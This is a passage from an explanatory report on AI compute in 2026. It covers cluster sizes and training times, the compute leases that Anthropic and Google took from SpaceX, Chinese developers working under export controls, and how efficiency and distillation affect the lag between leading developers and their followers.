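SemiAnalysis's November figures and Musk's comments suggest that small blocks of chips were getting cheaper late in 2026. That helps a developer with experiments, small models and serving, but not with a frontier run, as these times for 350 million H100-hours show:

| Cluster | Size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up's cluster | 1,000 H100s | 40 years |
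| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 chips | 7.3 years |
| JUPITER, EU | About 24,000 chips | 20 months |
| Colossus 2, SpaceX | Equivalent of 1.11 million H100s | 13 days |

The table treats the British and European chips as equal to H100s and assumes each cluster works on nothing else. The figure for Colossus 2, in Memphis, comes from iXBT's *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's data for early November. SpaceX rents out part of that site, so the cluster couldn't really finish in 13 days.

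Training for longer doesn't solve the problem, because a run that starts later can use better methods. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the best model from a fixed cluster by a fixed date comes from a run lasting 1 ÷ ln g years, or about 11 months when g is 3. A developer that starts earlier than that gains chip-hours but loses more by using older methods. In 11 months, 1,000 H100s provide 8 million chip-hours, about 2.3% of what Grok 4 needed.

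A developer also cannot rent many small clusters and connect them over the internet. In the usual form of training, copies of the model combine their updates after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of updates is 2 terabytes. Sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes 27 minutes. If training needs 100,000 steps, the transfers alone would take five years.

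Developers can reduce these obstacles by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often. Epoch AI expects that leading companies may spread a training run across several clusters when they can't build one large enough. But they would be joining a few very large sites with fast connections, which is much easier than joining hundreds of small sites with different owners.

### Renting from a rival

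A developer can rent a large cluster instead of owning one, and in 2026 some of the biggest developers began renting from competitors. xAI had built the first Colossus data centre to train Grok, its rival to Claude and Google's Gemini. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown visited Musk at xAI's offices in late March, during Anthropic's run of service failures, to negotiate for some of xAI's chips.

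Anthropic announced in May, in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, that within the month it would get all of Colossus 1, a competitor's training cluster with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The deal directly relieved a shortage for Anthropic's customers. The company immediately doubled the five-hour limits on its coding agent for most paying customers and dropped the tighter busy-hour limits for individual subscribers.

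The arrangement grew quickly. Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The monthly payment later rose to $3.1 billion. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* stated that a single customer, reportedly Anthropic, provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

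Google rents from SpaceX too, although it owns more AI compute than any other company. It agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for at least 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related equipment, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Google Are Paying SpaceX $2.17 Billion Every Month*. That is about $11.50 per GPU-hour. In ETV Bharat's *Following Anthropic, Google Is Also Set To Pay SpaceX In Billions* (2026), Google described the deal as temporary capacity to meet unexpectedly high demand for its business agents.

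SpaceX still develops its own models. According to its share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting out other capacity. But if SpaceX earns more by renting chips to a leading developer than by using them to catch up, scarcity moves compute towards the developers with the most paying customers, regardless of who built the data centre.

Depending on a rival for compute has risks. Meta considered letting Anthropic use some of its chips but decided against it for the time being. From early 2027, SpaceX can end its agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, which is shorter than some training runs. The leases show that a frontier developer can do without its own data centres, but very few companies can pay $1 billion a month to rent them.

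### Chinese developers under export controls

The experience of Chinese developers is the hardest test of whether efficiency can replace compute, because American export controls prevent them from buying Nvidia's best chips even when they have the money.

Those chips are scarce in China for other reasons too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (November 2026). The United States allows some sales of the H200, but the Chinese government was withholding approval for large imports, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. Chinese companies had ordered more than 6 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that doesn't need special permission, but Nvidia could make at most half that many in 2027. The card has less than a third of the memory of a B300 and lacks the fast links that large training runs need.

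Chinese companies can still legally rent better chips abroad. Tencent has a deal with Oracle for 100,000 GPUs in South-East Asia, and Moonshot has discussed renting at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe to serve its models. But the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to provide at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied this, and the rule reportedly applies only to new agreements.

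A partner that follows the rule and wants to rent 4,900 chips to Chinese companies must find other customers for 5,100. One company in Singapore said such customers were hard to find outside the United States. Data centres that can't find them may have to withdraw capacity, so the rule could leave chips idle in Asia while Chinese developers still need them.

Prices suggest how severe the shortage is. A B300 server that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly cost $2.8 million in China in October. At that price, a developer would need to be almost five times as efficient as one elsewhere to get the same work for its money.

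Chinese-made chips fill only part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) examines one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In November 2026 the site had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. If Huawei could use the whole site for one job, a training run the size of the one for Grok 4, which was released in July 2025, would take about six months. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

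Horinger has enough electricity but too few good chips. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the study, a leading Chinese data centre gets only about 40 per cent as much computing from the same power as an American one. Horinger also cost more, at about $79,000 per H100 equivalent, compared with about $50,000 at a large site Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI based its estimate on cooling equipment visible in satellite images and on Huawei's chip sales, so the numbers may be off, but probably not by enough to close a 14-fold gap.

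Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, each about a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell, and delivers almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip rack, according to SemiAnalysis. But it costs about $8 million, compared with $2.6 million for Nvidia's, and uses about four times as much electricity, as ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* reported in February. Chinese developers also prefer to train on Western chips because the software for Chinese ones is less reliable, according to Epoch AI. Still, the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Cunningham examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

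The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China had the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s in total in October 2026, including imported, smuggled and rented chips (ServerNews, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026). If OpenAI quadruples its compute again in 2026, it alone will have the equivalent of about 7 million by the end of the year.

People disagree about how short of compute China is. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the amount and type of compute used to train Anthropic's Mythos model was "abundantly available in China" (TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns of "enormous" China compute capacity*). Anthropic argues that a lack of compute holds back Chinese developers. Both have an interest in the answer, since Huang wants to sell chips to China and Anthropic competes with Chinese models. Both could be partly right. A country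 with 4.6 million H100 equivalents has enough for a frontier training run, but perhaps no single Chinese developer can use enough of them, and each also needs chips for experiments and customers.

### What efficiency made up for

The Chinese companies are surprisingly close to the frontier for developers with so little compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training but leads by only 6.5 months. Without distillation, it would expect a lead of about 13 months (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). The earlier formula gives a similar lead of ln 16 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 1.02 years, or about 12 months.

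On this estimate, distillation recovered about half of the time that Chinese developers would otherwise have lost. The estimate depends on how quickly the frontier is assumed to move, and the developers' own better methods could explain part of the recovery. DeepSeek, for example, invented a way to compress stored context, and other developers later used the method. The Chinese government rejects the accusation that its companies distil American models maliciously.

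Epoch AI found that American companies had built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025 and four months behind in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Four months corresponded to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found that the best scores have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. A developer can therefore stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows.

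The gap looks smaller on some other measures. The Next Web (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index found the best Chinese model only 2.7 per cent behind in a ranking based on people's preferences. In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But American and British officials who tested K3's hacking abilities found them well below those of the newest American models. A distilled model may do well on tasks like those it was trained on and worse on others, so a single benchmark can make the gap look almost closed.

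The gap has also closed and reopened several times. SemiAnalysis describes three cycles, for larger models, reasoning and agents. In each, a leading company made a discovery and pulled ahead, then the others worked out how to copy it. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every four to six months a new open-weight model sets off talk that the gap has never been smaller. Efficiency will therefore seem closer to beating scale if the gap is measured just after such a release than if it is measured after the next American breakthrough.

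Despite efficiency gains, Chinese developers also lack enough chips to serve their customers. Copying answers from a rival's model doesn't remove the need for chips to serve millions of users. Moonshot wants the European chips for this purpose, and one source said a supplier had proposed charging it 30 to 50 per cent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer.

### A fixed level of ability and the frontier

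Whether efficiency spreads AI or entrenches the largest developers depends on the measure. The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling, so more developers can reach it each year. Many users, such as a hospital that needs help with letters, only need a model that can do their task. The chief technology officer of Mozilla, the company behind the Firefox browser, told Axios that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less.

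Efficiency is one reason for this spread. Another is that companies with far more compute give away the parameters of models that most of their users could never have trained. These companies can stop doing so. Meta argued strongly for open models in 2024 but later planned to release its next generation closed, at least at first, and Alibaba has also released more closed models.

At the frontier, efficiency has so far favoured the developers with the most compute. They have used the gains to train larger models, and the cost of the largest runs has risen about tenfold since GPT-4. Efficiency alone didn't cause this, since the same companies also raised large sums of money. Efficiency also doesn't guarantee any one company's place at the frontier. xAI started only in 2023 and was among the five developers with the most compute two years later, though it got there by buying chips rather than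 by needing fewer of them.

The lag between frontier developers and everyone else matters most for dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to encounter capabilities such as hacking or designing biological weapons first, and many others to reproduce them later. During the lag, software companies can fix the flaws that a new model finds, and governments need to monitor only a few developers. The lag has recently averaged four to seven months for open-weight and Chinese models. A more efficient training method shortens it if followers learn the method quickly, and lengthens it if the leaders keep the method secret.
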